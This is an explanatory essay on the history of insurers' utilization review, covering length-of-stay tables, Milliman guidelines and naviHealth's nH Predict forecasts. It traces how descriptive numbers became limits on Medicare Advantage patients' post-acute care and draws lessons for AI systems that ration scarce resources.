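# Lessons from managed care's utilization review for AI that rations scarce resources

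## What utilization review is and how it began

Utilization review is the practice by which a health insurer decides, case by case, whether to pay for care that a doctor has ordered. Reviewers do this before, during and after treatment. They rely on statistics about earlier patients, such as how many days people with a broken hip usually spend in a nursing facility. The practice is nearly universal in the private plans of Medicare, the US federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over. Figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research group KFF, average out to 1.7 decisions before treatment per member in 2024.

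Insurers now use AI for some utilization review, but reviewers have used numbers about past patients to help decide what the next patient gets for about fifty years. The numbers were descriptive at first, but many came to be used as limits. Anyone building an AI system that controls access to something scarce faces the same risk, and managed care has left a long record of it.

### One patient, three reviews

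Ruth Adler, an invented patient, is 79 and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of Medicare in which the government pays an insurer a fixed amount per member. She falls and breaks a hip. Reviewing emergency care in advance isn't practical, so the hospital admits her before notifying the plan, and a surgeon repairs the hip. On the fifth day, her hospital doctor wants to move her to a skilled nursing facility for daily therapy until she can manage stairs.

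That is post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, which Medicare Advantage insurers refuse unusually often. They denied 7.7% of all requests for advance approval in 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), using figures from federal investigators, reports higher denial rates for the three institutional kinds of post-acute care, with the most expensive kinds denied most often. The payments below are averages for patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

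| Type of facility | What it provides | Medicare payment per stay, 2023 | Requests denied by Medicare Advantage insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term acute care hospital | Treatment for several serious conditions at once, usually for more than 25 days | $43,000 | 65% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Intensive therapy, for example after a stroke | $24,000 | 54% |
| Skilled nursing facility | Nursing and less intensive therapy | $16,000 | 12% |

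Ruth's first review is prior authorization, in which payment depends on approval in advance. The hospital sends a request, and she stays where she is until an answer comes. A nurse compares her chart with written criteria and approves the request if the chart meets them. Otherwise, the nurse typically passes the case to a physician reviewer, who decides from the record and perhaps a phone call. UnitedHealthcare's *Utilization Management and Review* lists medical directors, nurses and pharmacy staff among the people in the company's program.

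The nurse and the physician may not work for the insurer. Many plans hand post-acute requests to a contractor, and one contractor dominates. The American Hospital Association drew attention to this in June 2026, when the inspector general of the federal health department published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, had processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of them. Insurers that did the work in-house denied 11%, and other contractors 9%. The gap could be due to stricter reviewing or a different mix of patients, and the rates alone can't separate the two.

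A refusal at this stage delays care. When insurers initially denied a request for post-acute care, the care started five to six days late on average, and many members owe a daily charge for the hospital bed while they wait. About a quarter of Medicare Advantage denials are partial, as when a plan approves ten therapy sessions and the doctor asked for fourteen.

Suppose the plan approves Ruth's move and agrees to pay for a first week. Concurrent review then begins, in which a reviewer decides during the stay whether the insurer will cover more days. The facility sends therapy notes every few days, and the reviewer extends the approval or ends it. Reviewers vary a good deal in how closely they monitor stays. In California, some physician organizations do the reviews themselves, and *Physician organization care management capabilities associated with effective inpatient utilization management*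 links effective programs to nurses who visit the hospital every day.

Until recently, some Medicare Advantage plans maintained that a decision made during a patient's stay was not a formal coverage decision, so the patient could not appeal it. CPR (2025), a coalition of rehabilitation groups, described this practice in a memo on the federal rule that ended it.

On day 17 the reviewer ends Ruth's coverage. Formally, this decides only who pays. The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Material Relating to Professional Standards Review Organizations* (1974) reprints the committee's 1972 report on an earlier Medicare review program. That report explained that a reviewer's disapproval would not require the doctor to discharge anyone. It also mentioned warning patients in advance so they could arrange other care or another way to pay. Ruth has neither, so she goes home. For most people, denying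 payment has much the same effect as denying care, at least when the care costs thousands of dollars.

Retrospective review comes last, after Ruth has left the facility. The plan checks the facility's bill against her records and may refuse to pay part of it. She has already had the care, so the dispute is mostly about which organization pays for it. An earlier approval doesn't always guarantee payment, though for inpatient hospital admissions, CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare, now bars plans from reopening an approval except for obvious error or fraud.

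All three reviews check whether care is medically necessary, which it must be for the insurer to cover it. A contract or a statute sets the wording of this standard. Medicare's statute bars payment for anything not "reasonable or necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". That wording leaves the reviewer a lot of discretion, and much of the history below is about attempts to limit it with numbers.

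### Who earns more from more care

Under fee-for-service payment, doctors and hospitals earn more by providing more services, and insured patients have little reason to object. Capitation reverses this incentive by giving the provider or organization a fixed sum per person for a period and letting it keep whatever it doesn't spend on care. A health maintenance organization (HMO) works this way, providing care to its members for a fixed premium through its own or contracted doctors. HMOs are one form of managed care, the general name for health insurance that controls cost by choosing the providers, reviewing the care, or both.

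Ruth's insurer receives a capitated payment, a fixed amount per member, so each day she spends in the nursing facility costs it money, other things equal. The government does not necessarily share in the saving when she leaves. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Fuglesten Biniek and colleagues, 2026) reports an official estimate that Medicare pays these plans 14% more per person than it would spend on similar people in traditional Medicare, or $76 billion extra this year.

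### From hospital committees to employers

Utilization review began with doctors checking one another. Some American hospitals set up committees during the Second World War to ration scarce beds, and in the 1950s insurers and hospitals started to review past stays for waste. By the early 1960s, more than fifty Blue Cross plans, the big nonprofit hospital insurers, were examining length of stay. More than two dozen required doctors to certify that a patient needed further care after a set number of days.

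Congress borrowed the committee model when it created Medicare in 1965, requiring every participating hospital to have a committee of its own physicians judge whether stays were necessary. Costs then far exceeded projections, and the Senate Finance Committee concluded that review in Medicare was "more form than substance". Doctors were judging colleagues at their own hospital, case by case, with no agreed standard. Where a standard did exist, it was a crude check on the seventh, twelfth or eighteenth day, regardless of the patient's age or illness.

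The replacement, the Professional Standards Review Organization (PSRO), became law in October 1972. Senator Wallace Bennett of Utah had based the plan on a proposal from the American Medical Association, which later turned against it. Each PSRO was a nonprofit body of local physicians, independent of any one hospital, and only a physician could make a final adverse decision. Its reviewers would use regional norms specific to age and diagnosis. The attending doctor would generally have to justify a longer stay by the time half of similar patients had gone home.

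The Association complained that norms would produce "cookbook medicine". Bennett replied that the norms were only checkpoints, that local doctors would write them, and that they allowed a range of acceptable treatment. The Finance Committee had also called the date "a logical checkpoint" for the doctor and not "a barrier to further necessary hospital care".

PSROs disappointed nearly everyone. The Institute of Medicine's *Medicare* (1990) describes a program whose backers never agreed on its purpose: Congress saw it as cost control, the physicians saw it as quality assurance, and the agency in charge saw it as both. The Congressional Budget Office (1981) found that in practice the program put more weight on restraining hospital use than on quality of care. Much of the reviewing also went back to the hospitals, because PSROs could delegate it and had budgetary reasons to do so. In 1982 Congress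 replaced PSROs with statewide peer review organizations.

Private payers adopted utilization review later but moved faster. Congress passed the HMO Act in 1973 to encourage prepaid plans, and HMO membership grew from 6 million in 1976 to over 32 million in 1988. As premiums rose, employers began to require approval before a hospital admission. A 1983 survey found that 14% of corporate health plans required it for nonemergency admissions, and another survey found the requirement at 95 of 100 large firms by 1988. The samples differ, so the true rise was probably less steep, but the direction is clear.

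The Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989) gave the new practice its standard definition under the name utilization management. The term covered techniques that purchasers of health benefits use to manage costs by influencing decisions about patients through "case-by-case assessments of the appropriateness of care" before patients receive it. The definition excludes flat benefit limits, which don't depend on the individual case, and retrospective review, which happens too late to change the care. Utilization review, in its broader sense, includes retrospective review.

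Review in 1989 was fairly mild. In a typical case from the same volume, a surgeon planned to admit a woman two days before a gallbladder operation. The reviewer accepted the operation and the hospital stay but questioned the two days beforehand, and the surgeon gave way. The Institute of Medicine estimated that reviewers refused perhaps 1 to 2% of cases outright. The Medicare Advantage refusal rate in 2024 was several times higher, but the patients and services differ enough that the comparison is only suggestive. In the 1990s many patients and doctors turned against managed care, and state legislatures responded with laws to restrain it.

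### The case for review

Insurers were responding to a real problem. Fee-for-service payment rewards excess care, and by the 1980s researchers had good evidence of it. Studies of neighboring areas often found two- to fourfold differences in how frequently doctors performed a given procedure. Some of that variation reflected real need. One rural county in Minnesota had 80% more hospital admissions for heart attack than the state average, and epidemiologists found signs that its residents had more heart disease. But the variation was widest where doctors disagreed about when to operate, which is hard to explain by illness alone.

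Other researchers compared individual cases with explicit clinical criteria. The Institute of Medicine cites work by the Rand Corporation, a research institute, in which reviewers judged that only 35% of operations to clear the arteries leading to the brain were appropriate. Unnecessary surgery can harm patients as well as waste money, and for a third or more of coronary bypass operations, the risk to the patient may have equaled or exceeded the expected benefit.

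Long hospital stays show a similar pattern, and not only in America. *Determining appropriateness for rehabilitation or other subacute care* (Poulos and Eagar, 2007) reviewed the international literature and found that studies classed between 19% and 60% of days in acute hospitals as inappropriate. Premature discharge and other underuse came to less than 4%, although far fewer researchers had looked for it. Hospitals could avoid only about half of the unnecessary days without extra resources, because patients were often waiting for a test, a consultation or a place elsewhere, and cutting off payment doesn't create that place.

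Insurers make much the same case today. When the inspector general's figures came out, the industry group AHIP told MedCity News (2026) that they did not account for wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care. Insurers' views vary more in private. *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage*, an interview study, quotes some plan representatives who want to cut costs or catch "bad actors" and others who doubt that prior authorization is the right tool for home health care.

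### Norm, forecast, target, quota

The case for checking care is therefore strong, but it does little to settle what should happen when a patient stays past the expected number of days. Distinguishing four terms helps with that question.

If half of patients with Ruth's age and injury leave the nursing facility by day 20, that figure is a norm, a description of what similar patients usually receive. A program such as nH Predict, which naviHealth has used for post-acute stays, might estimate from her details that she will stay 17 days. That estimate is a forecast, a prediction for one patient based on the records of similar ones. If her reviewer's manager then scores staff on how closely stays match the estimates, 17 days becomes a target, a number that people are judged against. If coverage ends on day 17 whatever her therapist reports, it is a quota, a number that in practice caps access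 regardless of need.

The figure is 17 at each of the last three steps, but its use changes from a forecast to a quota. Better software would not reverse that change. Even if the median were perfectly accurate, half of the patients would reach or pass it, which is why the Finance Committee could treat reaching it as a good reason to ask a question but not to stop paying.

As early as the 1980s, peer review organizations signed federal contracts to cut Medicare hospital admissions by set percentages, before anyone had seen the patients. But norms don't always become quotas. Poulos and Eagar note that hospitals outside the United States have mostly used the same kind of review tools to help move patients to suitable care, without approving or denying payment for individuals.

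### A budget is not a bed

A state medical society told the Finance Committee, "Where hospital beds are in short supply, utilization review is fully effective." It added that review was often token where beds were plentiful. The scarcity it described was physical. If a ward is full, a patient who stays too long keeps another one out, and doctors can see both patients.

Employers' review grew in the 1980s under the opposite conditions. Average occupancy in community hospitals fell from 76% in 1980 to 65% in 1987, so beds stood empty while reviewers checked the length of patients' stays. The scarce resource was the money that purchasers were willing to spend. An insurer chooses that limit and can change it, whereas nobody can decide to have more donor livers this week.

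When a transplant program passes over one patient, another patient gets the organ. But when Ruth's plan ends her coverage on day 17, her bed may go to someone else or to nobody, and the plan keeps the money, which it may use for other members' care, lower premiums or profit. The Institute of Medicine's 1989 committee held that refusing to pay for an unnecessary service "is not rationing per se", which is right if the service is in fact unnecessary. If Ruth still can't climb her stairs, the plan has rationed her care without being able to show that another patient needed the bed more.

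## How length-of-stay norms became limits on care

Since the 1970s, reviewers have taken the expected length of a stay mainly from tables of past hospital stays, commercial guidelines for uncomplicated patients, and software that compares a patient with others on file. The people responsible for each source described its number as a guide. That was fairly accurate for the tables, mainly because hospitals at the time had little financial reason to send patients home early.

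### Tables of past stays

The best-known tables came from the Professional Activity Study, a data service for hospitals in Ann Arbor, Michigan. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Origins of Utilization Management* (1989), the American College of Surgeons started it to find ways to summarize patient records for hospitals' own audit committees. For each discharged patient, a clerk at a member hospital copied the age, diagnoses, operations and dates onto a standard form. The service pooled these forms and published the results by diagnosis, with separate rows for different ages, patients with and without an operation, and patients with one diagnosis or several. Each row gave an average stay and a set of percentiles.

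A length-of-stay percentile is easy to turn into a date. Suppose Ruth had broken her hip in 1977, and the table's row for women of her age gave a 50th percentile of 18 days and a 75th percentile of 26 (both figures are invented). A review coordinator, usually a nurse, would have looked up the row when Ruth was admitted and marked day 18 in her chart. If Ruth was still in the hospital then, the coordinator would set a later date if her chart justified one, and otherwise take the case to a physician.

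The percentile used to set the review date determined how many doctors had to justify a patient's stay. Only one patient in ten reaches a review date set at the 90th percentile. PSROs commonly used the 50th, but no medical fact makes that the right point to begin review.

The rows also reflected local habits. Hospitals in the West discharged patients sooner than hospitals in the Northeast, and the service published regional tables, so a patient in Boston could go days longer without a review than a similar patient in Seattle. A reviewer can use such a table to see that a stay is unusual for the region, but not to judge whether the usual stay is too long or too short.

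The review date had some force because Medicare could refuse to pay for days that the reviewer didn't certify. But until 1983, Medicare paid hospitals for the costs they reported, so an extra day usually brought in more money. In most places, the hospital also did its own reviewing. The Institute of Medicine says that PSROs had little power to penalize doctors for inappropriate care. If Ruth's doctor had wanted her to stay past day 18, a short note would probably have been enough.

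Other reviewers judged individual days of a stay, regardless of the diagnosis or how long the patient had already been in the hospital. Paul Gertman and Joseph Restuccia, researchers at Boston University, published a method for doing this, the Appropriateness Evaluation Protocol, in 1981. The reviewer checks the day against a list of reasons a patient would need to be in a hospital, such as an operation or intravenous treatment that day. One item is enough to justify the day, and the reviewer can overrule the list when following it would be foolish.

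InterQual, a commercial set of criteria, also starts from the patient's condition. The criteria cover the severity of the illness and the intensity of the treatment. InterQual's clients included some 2,000 hospitals and hundreds of health plans, according to Lippman's *Myth and management in American hospitals*, a 2001 article for employers who buy health insurance.

The two methods can disagree about the same patient. If Ruth has an infection on day 19 and needs intravenous antibiotics, the table flags her and the criteria don't. If she has been well since day 9 and is only waiting for a nursing-home place, the criteria flag her, but the table doesn't until day 18. Criteria can therefore end a stay sooner than a table would, but at least the decision is based on Ruth's own condition.

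Criteria take more work to apply, since someone has to read the chart, and they don't give a purchaser a number of days to plan around. Some insurers wanted both criteria and day counts. PacifiCare, a California-based insurer with more than four million members, used InterQual, which one of its vice presidents said would never specify a three-day stay for an illness. PacifiCare then "piggybacked" length-of-stay data from another firm onto the criteria.

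### Milliman's goal stays

In 1983 Congress changed Medicare to pay hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, based mainly on the diagnosis. A hospital could keep whatever it didn't spend, so each extra day now cost it money. Around this time Richard Doyle, an internist trying to help hospitals cope with Medicare's payments, began work on what became the most widely used length-of-stay guidelines in the country.

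Doyle relied on other doctors' opinions for his data. Lowes recounts in *Hospital-stay guidelines* that Doyle asked them how they would treat an uncomplicated patient and how they expected the recovery to go. He had little documentation to show when he brought a prototype to Milliman & Robertson, an actuarial firm in Seattle. The firm later licensed its guidelines to insurers covering close to 100 million Americans, and it didn't publish an edition with references until December 1998.

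Each guideline gave a goal length of stay and a day-by-day course of recovery. In the heart failure guideline, the patient has tests and starts oxygen and intravenous drugs on the first day. On the second day, the patient is alert, the fluid has cleared from the lungs, pills have replaced the intravenous drugs, and the patient goes home. Milliman set the goal at one day, but the national average was 5.5 days and only 8.2% of cases met the goal. Such a goal was a much stricter standard than the median in the hospital tables.

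James Schibanoff, the editor in chief of the guidelines, thought that critics who made such comparisons had missed the point. He told Lippman that meeting a goal is "like getting an A in a course." The firm maintained that its goals were targets, not norms, and that it drew them from research and the best practice it had seen around the country. By Schibanoff's count, about 45% of pediatric patients in California and Washington met the goals.

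The guidelines applied only to uncomplicated patients and assumed that services such as home nursing and weekend scans were available. A "day" meant a stage of recovery, so a heart patient whose lungs hadn't cleared was still on day one, no matter how long ago they had been admitted. The preface to each volume said insurers should not use the volume as "the sole basis for denying authorization for treatment."

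Many doctors objected to the numbers themselves. Lowes asked some of the researchers whose work Milliman cited what they thought of the goals. Bartolome Celli, who had chaired the committee behind the cited standards for chronic lung disease, said the standards contradicted Milliman's two-day goal because the committee had found too little evidence to set any number of days. Laura Wexler, a cardiologist who helped prepare the cited heart-failure guidelines, said the committee hadn't discussed length of stay at all. For bacterial meningitis in children, Milliman's goal was three days, but uncomplicated cases averaged 8.5 days, and one cited article had recommended six.

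Milliman had other evidence for the heart-failure goal, a California database in which 17% of HMO patients went home within a day. But the database left out Medicare patients, so it missed most elderly people, who make up the bulk of heart-failure cases. It also didn't show how many of the patients who left early were readmitted.

Someone at the insurance company has to decide whether a patient counts as complicated, and Yank Coble, then president-elect of the American Medical Association, thought that person was usually unqualified to do it.

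Others defended the guidelines and blamed insurers for applying them rigidly. *Avoiding LOS quick-fix mentality is crucial*, an article for hospital managers, reports a complaint from the Maryland Hospital Association that several insurers treated the guidelines as absolute standards and refused to pay for any days beyond them. Gary Brace, a Milliman actuary, called this an "incorrect interpretation" and said that patients with other illnesses needed clinical judgment.

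Hospitals in New York had similar trouble. Pat Wang of the Greater New York Hospital Association said some plans were "unbelievably rigid," while others phoned the doctor when they were unsure. Two patients on the same floor with the same diagnosis could get very different results. Hospitals repeatedly told a colleague of Wang's that insurers' nurses counted a Milliman day as 24 hours. Robert Bruckman, who wrote some of Milliman's guidelines, said that some clients wouldn't pay to train their staff and that some insurers may have used the guidelines as a pretext for cutting hospital costs.

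Both complaints seem right. Insurers ignored the instructions, but the instructions were easy to ignore. A reviewer can easily count days, but finding out whether a patient's lungs have cleared, or whether the hospital does scans on a Sunday, takes a phone call or a careful reading of the chart. An insurer that skips this step saves on staff time and hospital bills, and Milliman was selling its numbers to companies that had this incentive. When Lippman asked whether the firm had a responsibility to step in if it learned of misuse, Schibanoff replied, "What other industry does that?"

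The goals could work well where there were services to support them. A Kaiser medical group on the East Coast reported a good experience with them. Robert Parker, a Chicago internist, had found them easy to meet while running a well-equipped clinic in Urbana, Illinois. His next employer, a Chicago health system, sometimes had too few staff to wheel patients to radiology, so patients stayed longer. A reviewer who refuses to pay for those extra days may be right that the patient didn't need them, but refusing payment doesn't get the patient to radiology any sooner.

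Milliman's most notorious goal, 24 hours in the hospital after a normal birth, helped prompt Congress to pass a minimum-stay law in 1996. In 2001 the firm added a section to its guidelines that explained why some patients need longer stays and gave rough estimates of how much longer.

### How nH Predict makes a forecast

Milliman's guidelines are still used under the name MCG. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes MCG and InterQual as the two companies that dominate the market. By then, many insurers were also buying forecasts for individual patients.

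Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, saw an opportunity in nursing care. Medicare covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, but after day 20 the patient owes a daily charge. Scully said on a podcast that many Medicare Advantage patients were staying 20 days because the rules allowed it: "It was just like Pavlov's bell." If he was right, a payment rule determined how long many patients stayed before any algorithm did.

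Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, write that Scully then paid $6 million for a small analytics firm with a promising algorithm and renamed it naviHealth. The company offered to manage patients' care for 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and to share any savings with the insurer. UnitedHealth bought it in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. By 2023, naviHealth served plans with more than 15 million members, about half of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

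To get a forecast from the nH Predict algorithm, a naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems. The case manager then uses a series of menus to record details such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether the patient can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and returns a six-page report. The report covers the patient's mobility and thinking, the therapy the patient is likely to need, an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. Staff run the algorithm while the patient is in the hospital and again after the move to a nursing facility.

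The process takes minutes. One case manager entered the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, and nH Predict estimated a 17-day stay.

nH Predict works like a much more detailed percentile table. The old tables could sort patients by age and diagnosis, while nH Predict can also factor in whether they can feed themselves. That should make its forecasts more accurate, but it is hard to know how accurate they are because naviHealth had published no study of the algorithm's performance by 2023 and would say little about who was in the database. The forecasts are also based on how long past patients stayed, which depends partly on what their insurers would pay for.

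naviHealth has consistently described nH Predict as a guide. In a statement for a KFF Health News story that Medical Xpress (2023) republished, its spokesman said that the company doesn't use the algorithm to make coverage decisions, that it helps with planning for discharge, and that the predicted stays "are estimates only." UnitedHealth repeated this in 2025, when a judge let part of a lawsuit over the algorithm go ahead. Its statement to Hilton (2025), in *Minnesota judge*, was that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that they follow Medicare's criteria.

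### 16.6 days

In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, entered a nursing facility with a shattered shoulder. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the nH Predict report for a case that matches hers. The report projected a stay of 16.6 days from the experience of "similar patients," and the insurer denied further coverage on day 17.

Ross and Herman report that Walter's medical notes showed she was in severe pain and couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate to assert that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed payment for more than three weeks of care.

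naviHealth's account could be literally true of this case, since the software didn't issue the denial. But a medical director had the forecast to hand and used it to argue that Walter had recovered. Her insurer was a regional company, Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth. Whatever UnitedHealth changed later, the forecast was already influencing at least some decisions.

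The forecast can also miss facts that would matter to any doctor. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, and UnitedHealthcare ended her coverage shortly after the 15 days were up. An outside reviewer agreed with the insurer, but a judge later ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay in full.

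KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes another member, Sullivan, who had a surgical wound that needed a new dressing every day. KFF Health News found that neither the denial notice nor the nH Predict report mentioned the wound or that Sullivan couldn't climb stairs. Sullivan stayed another 18 days and received a bill for $10,406.36.

### From forecast to staff target

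naviHealth's performance goals for its case managers are stronger evidence than cases like these, which don't show how often the forecast decided the outcome. Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that set the goals for these staff, who gather the records, run the algorithm and recommend either more time or a denial. In 2022 case managers had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. In 2023 the goal became less than 1%.

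The company measured this across all of a case manager's patients together. If the algorithm allotted 100 days to ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. One case manager had 27 patients at a time. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the group would have fewer than five days to spare. A single patient who needed an extra week would put the group over its limit, unless someone else left early.

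The change from 3% to 1% may be less drastic than it looks. The 2023 document specified that the figure included "short stays," where a patient soon goes back to the hospital or chooses to recover at home, while the 2022 document didn't mention them. Each short stay frees up days for other patients, so a patient who returned to the hospital on day 3 would improve the case manager's score. If naviHealth had previously left short stays out, the new goal might have been no harder to meet.

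A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% goal was one of several performance measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look at the reasons. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. Former case managers gave a different account. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that supervisors held her directly to the number. The company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay goal, and for late paperwork.

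STAT's reporting on the goals relies on three former employees, two of them anonymous, and people who leave a company unhappily may not be typical. But the documents confirm their most important claim, that naviHealth measured its case managers against the forecast.

Several former employees thought the algorithm gave a useful picture of what a patient would need. They objected to what happened after Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, bought the company. Managers pushed back when staff tried to extend care past the predicted date, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. In 2021 staff in at least two states complained that physician reviewers were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one of these reviewers "isn't necessarily reading" everything the case managers wrote.

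A training document told case managers how to respond when a nurse at the facility argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave. They were to explain that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients around the country, adjusted for severity, and the document suggested they ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question would be reasonable if asked out of curiosity, but as a scripted reply to someone who has just examined the patient, it puts the burden on the nurse to prove the projection wrong.

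### Refusals before a stay begins

The discussion of nH Predict above is about decisions to end a stay, but the figures that critics of UnitedHealthcare cite most often are about requests for admission to post-acute facilities. They come from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained data on these requests from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

| Insurer | Type of facility | Requests denied, 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
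|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| | Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana | Skilled nursing facility | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| | Long-term acute care hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
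| CVS (Aetna) | Skilled nursing facility | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| | Long-term acute care hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7% of post-acute requests in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, denials rose from about 3,000 a year to about 34,000. The increase barely showed in the company's published overall denial rate, which rose from 7.3% to 7.6%, because post-acute requests are a small share of the total.

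naviHealth took over these requests for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members during 2021, so 2022 was its first full year. The subcommittee's staff emphasize the timing, but timing doesn't prove cause, and several facts complicate the story. UnitedHealthcare's nursing-facility denials had already nearly tripled in 2020, before naviHealth managed them. Humana had been a naviHealth client since 2017, and its rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare also started from an unusually low rate, and even after the rise it refused a smaller share of nursing-facility requests than CVS did.

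It isn't clear that nH Predict had much influence on admissions. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a care coordinator running the algorithm to find the best placement for a hospital patient. The company told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that nH Predict made admission decisions. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth used the algorithm to screen admission requests until summer 2023. Asked about this, the company repeated that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions.

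There are at least two other candidates. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a separate model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those staff should check. Minutes from an internal committee meeting that April record faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate," attributed to evidence the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model in May, though it isn't clear how far the model applied to post-acute care.

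The other possible cause is a set of written rules, which involved no prediction. The rules barred frontline staff at naviHealth from approving nursing-facility care for most people who already lived in a nursing home, and for some patients with dementia or open wounds. These requests went to physicians, who employees said usually refused them. naviHealth disputed that and said that complex cases needed a physician. It dropped the restrictions in November 2023. Yet in June 2024 UnitedHealthcare was still denying 12.9% of nursing-facility requests, according to a letter from two members of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Either the rules weren't the main cause, or reviewers continued to apply much the same standard without them.

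Comparable figures for decisions to end a stay are harder to find. The same letter asked UnitedHealthcare how many members had received a notice ending their coverage in a nursing facility, and how long they had been there when they received it. Without those numbers, outsiders can't check how closely actual end dates follow the forecasts.

Humana's records show that denials can rise without any algorithm. Its refusals for long-term acute care hospitals rose by about 7% between 2019 and 2022. They rose by 54% from 2020 to 2022, but that figure is somewhat misleading because Humana had suspended some of its reviews during the pandemic. The subcommittee found no sign that predictive software was responsible for the increase. It did find that more than a hundred reviewers attended training sessions in late 2021, where presenters stressed that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention" and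 explained how to justify a denial.

In 2019 CVS tested a model that would approve some facility requests automatically. The company trained the model on its own past decisions and counted a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that CVS staff would have refused. For Medicare Advantage members, a cautious setting had a mistake rate of 1.5% and saved about $3.6 million, while a more generous setting had a rate of 2.1% and lost more than $400,000.

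The model made mistakes ten times as often on post-acute requests as on ordinary hospital admissions, and a later presentation suggested approving only 2% of post-acute requests automatically. CVS didn't use the model until 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. But its test couldn't detect wrongful refusals. If staff had wrongly refused a patient in 2018, a model that refused the next such patient would have counted as accurate.

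### What makes a number bind

Hospital tables, Milliman's goals and nH Predict all set a default end date for a stay. Once that date is in the file, the stay ends unless someone acts to extend it. This can be harmless. Ruth's coordinator in 1977 would have marked day 18 in the chart and expected to change it about half the time.

Justifying an exception became harder with each generation. Under the PSROs, a doctor usually had to persuade a colleague in the same building. With Milliman's guidelines, the doctor had to persuade an insurer's employee over the phone, and often couldn't look up the number in dispute, because the firm rented its guidelines to clients and they weren't in medical libraries. At naviHealth, the nursing home first had to convince a case manager, who then had to press a physician reviewer for more time. Lynch and two other former case managers said most such requests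 failed.

Case managers also had a reason not to ask for an extension, because each one counted against their own score. PSRO coordinators had no comparable goal. It is less clear whether insurers in the 1990s judged their nurses by how closely they kept to Milliman's goals. CVS came close to doing so in 2021, when it planned a review team for post-acute care that it would evaluate partly on how much nursing and rehabilitation stays fell.

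When a PSRO shortened a stay, Medicare saved money and the hospital that did the reviewing usually lost some, whereas an insurer that enforced a Milliman goal kept the savings itself. CVS estimated in October 2022 that automatically approving hospital and other inpatient admissions could save it at most $13.3 million in staff time, while denying such requests had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. Earlier that year, it had shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

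naviHealth's position was unusual in that it produced the forecast, managed the staff who applied it and, under the arrangement it first offered insurers, took a share of what they saved. A 2022 paper by Optum executives put the average saving at more than 20% for each episode of care. After 2020 the company that owned naviHealth also owned the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, so when one of that insurer's members left a nursing home on the predicted day, the money stayed in the same corporation.

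## What happens to patients and to the next forecast when a forecast is enforced

Even if nH Predict's forecasts were right on average, ending coverage on the forecast date would harm many patients, and the shortened stays could make later forecasts too low. A worked example with invented numbers illustrates how large both effects might be.

### A cap at the average

In this example, a large group of patients look alike on paper, all women of about Ruth's age with a repaired hip. Half need 14 days of nursing care or fewer, and one in ten needs about 30 days or more. Most stays are fairly short, but a few very long ones pull the average up to 16.6 days, which matches the projection in Frances Walter's case. The distribution is invented, not nH Predict's own. It is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the days follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.584.

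A forecast of 16.6 days for everyone in this group is right on average. Over a thousand patients, it would predict total bed-days very closely, which would help a nursing home plan its staffing.

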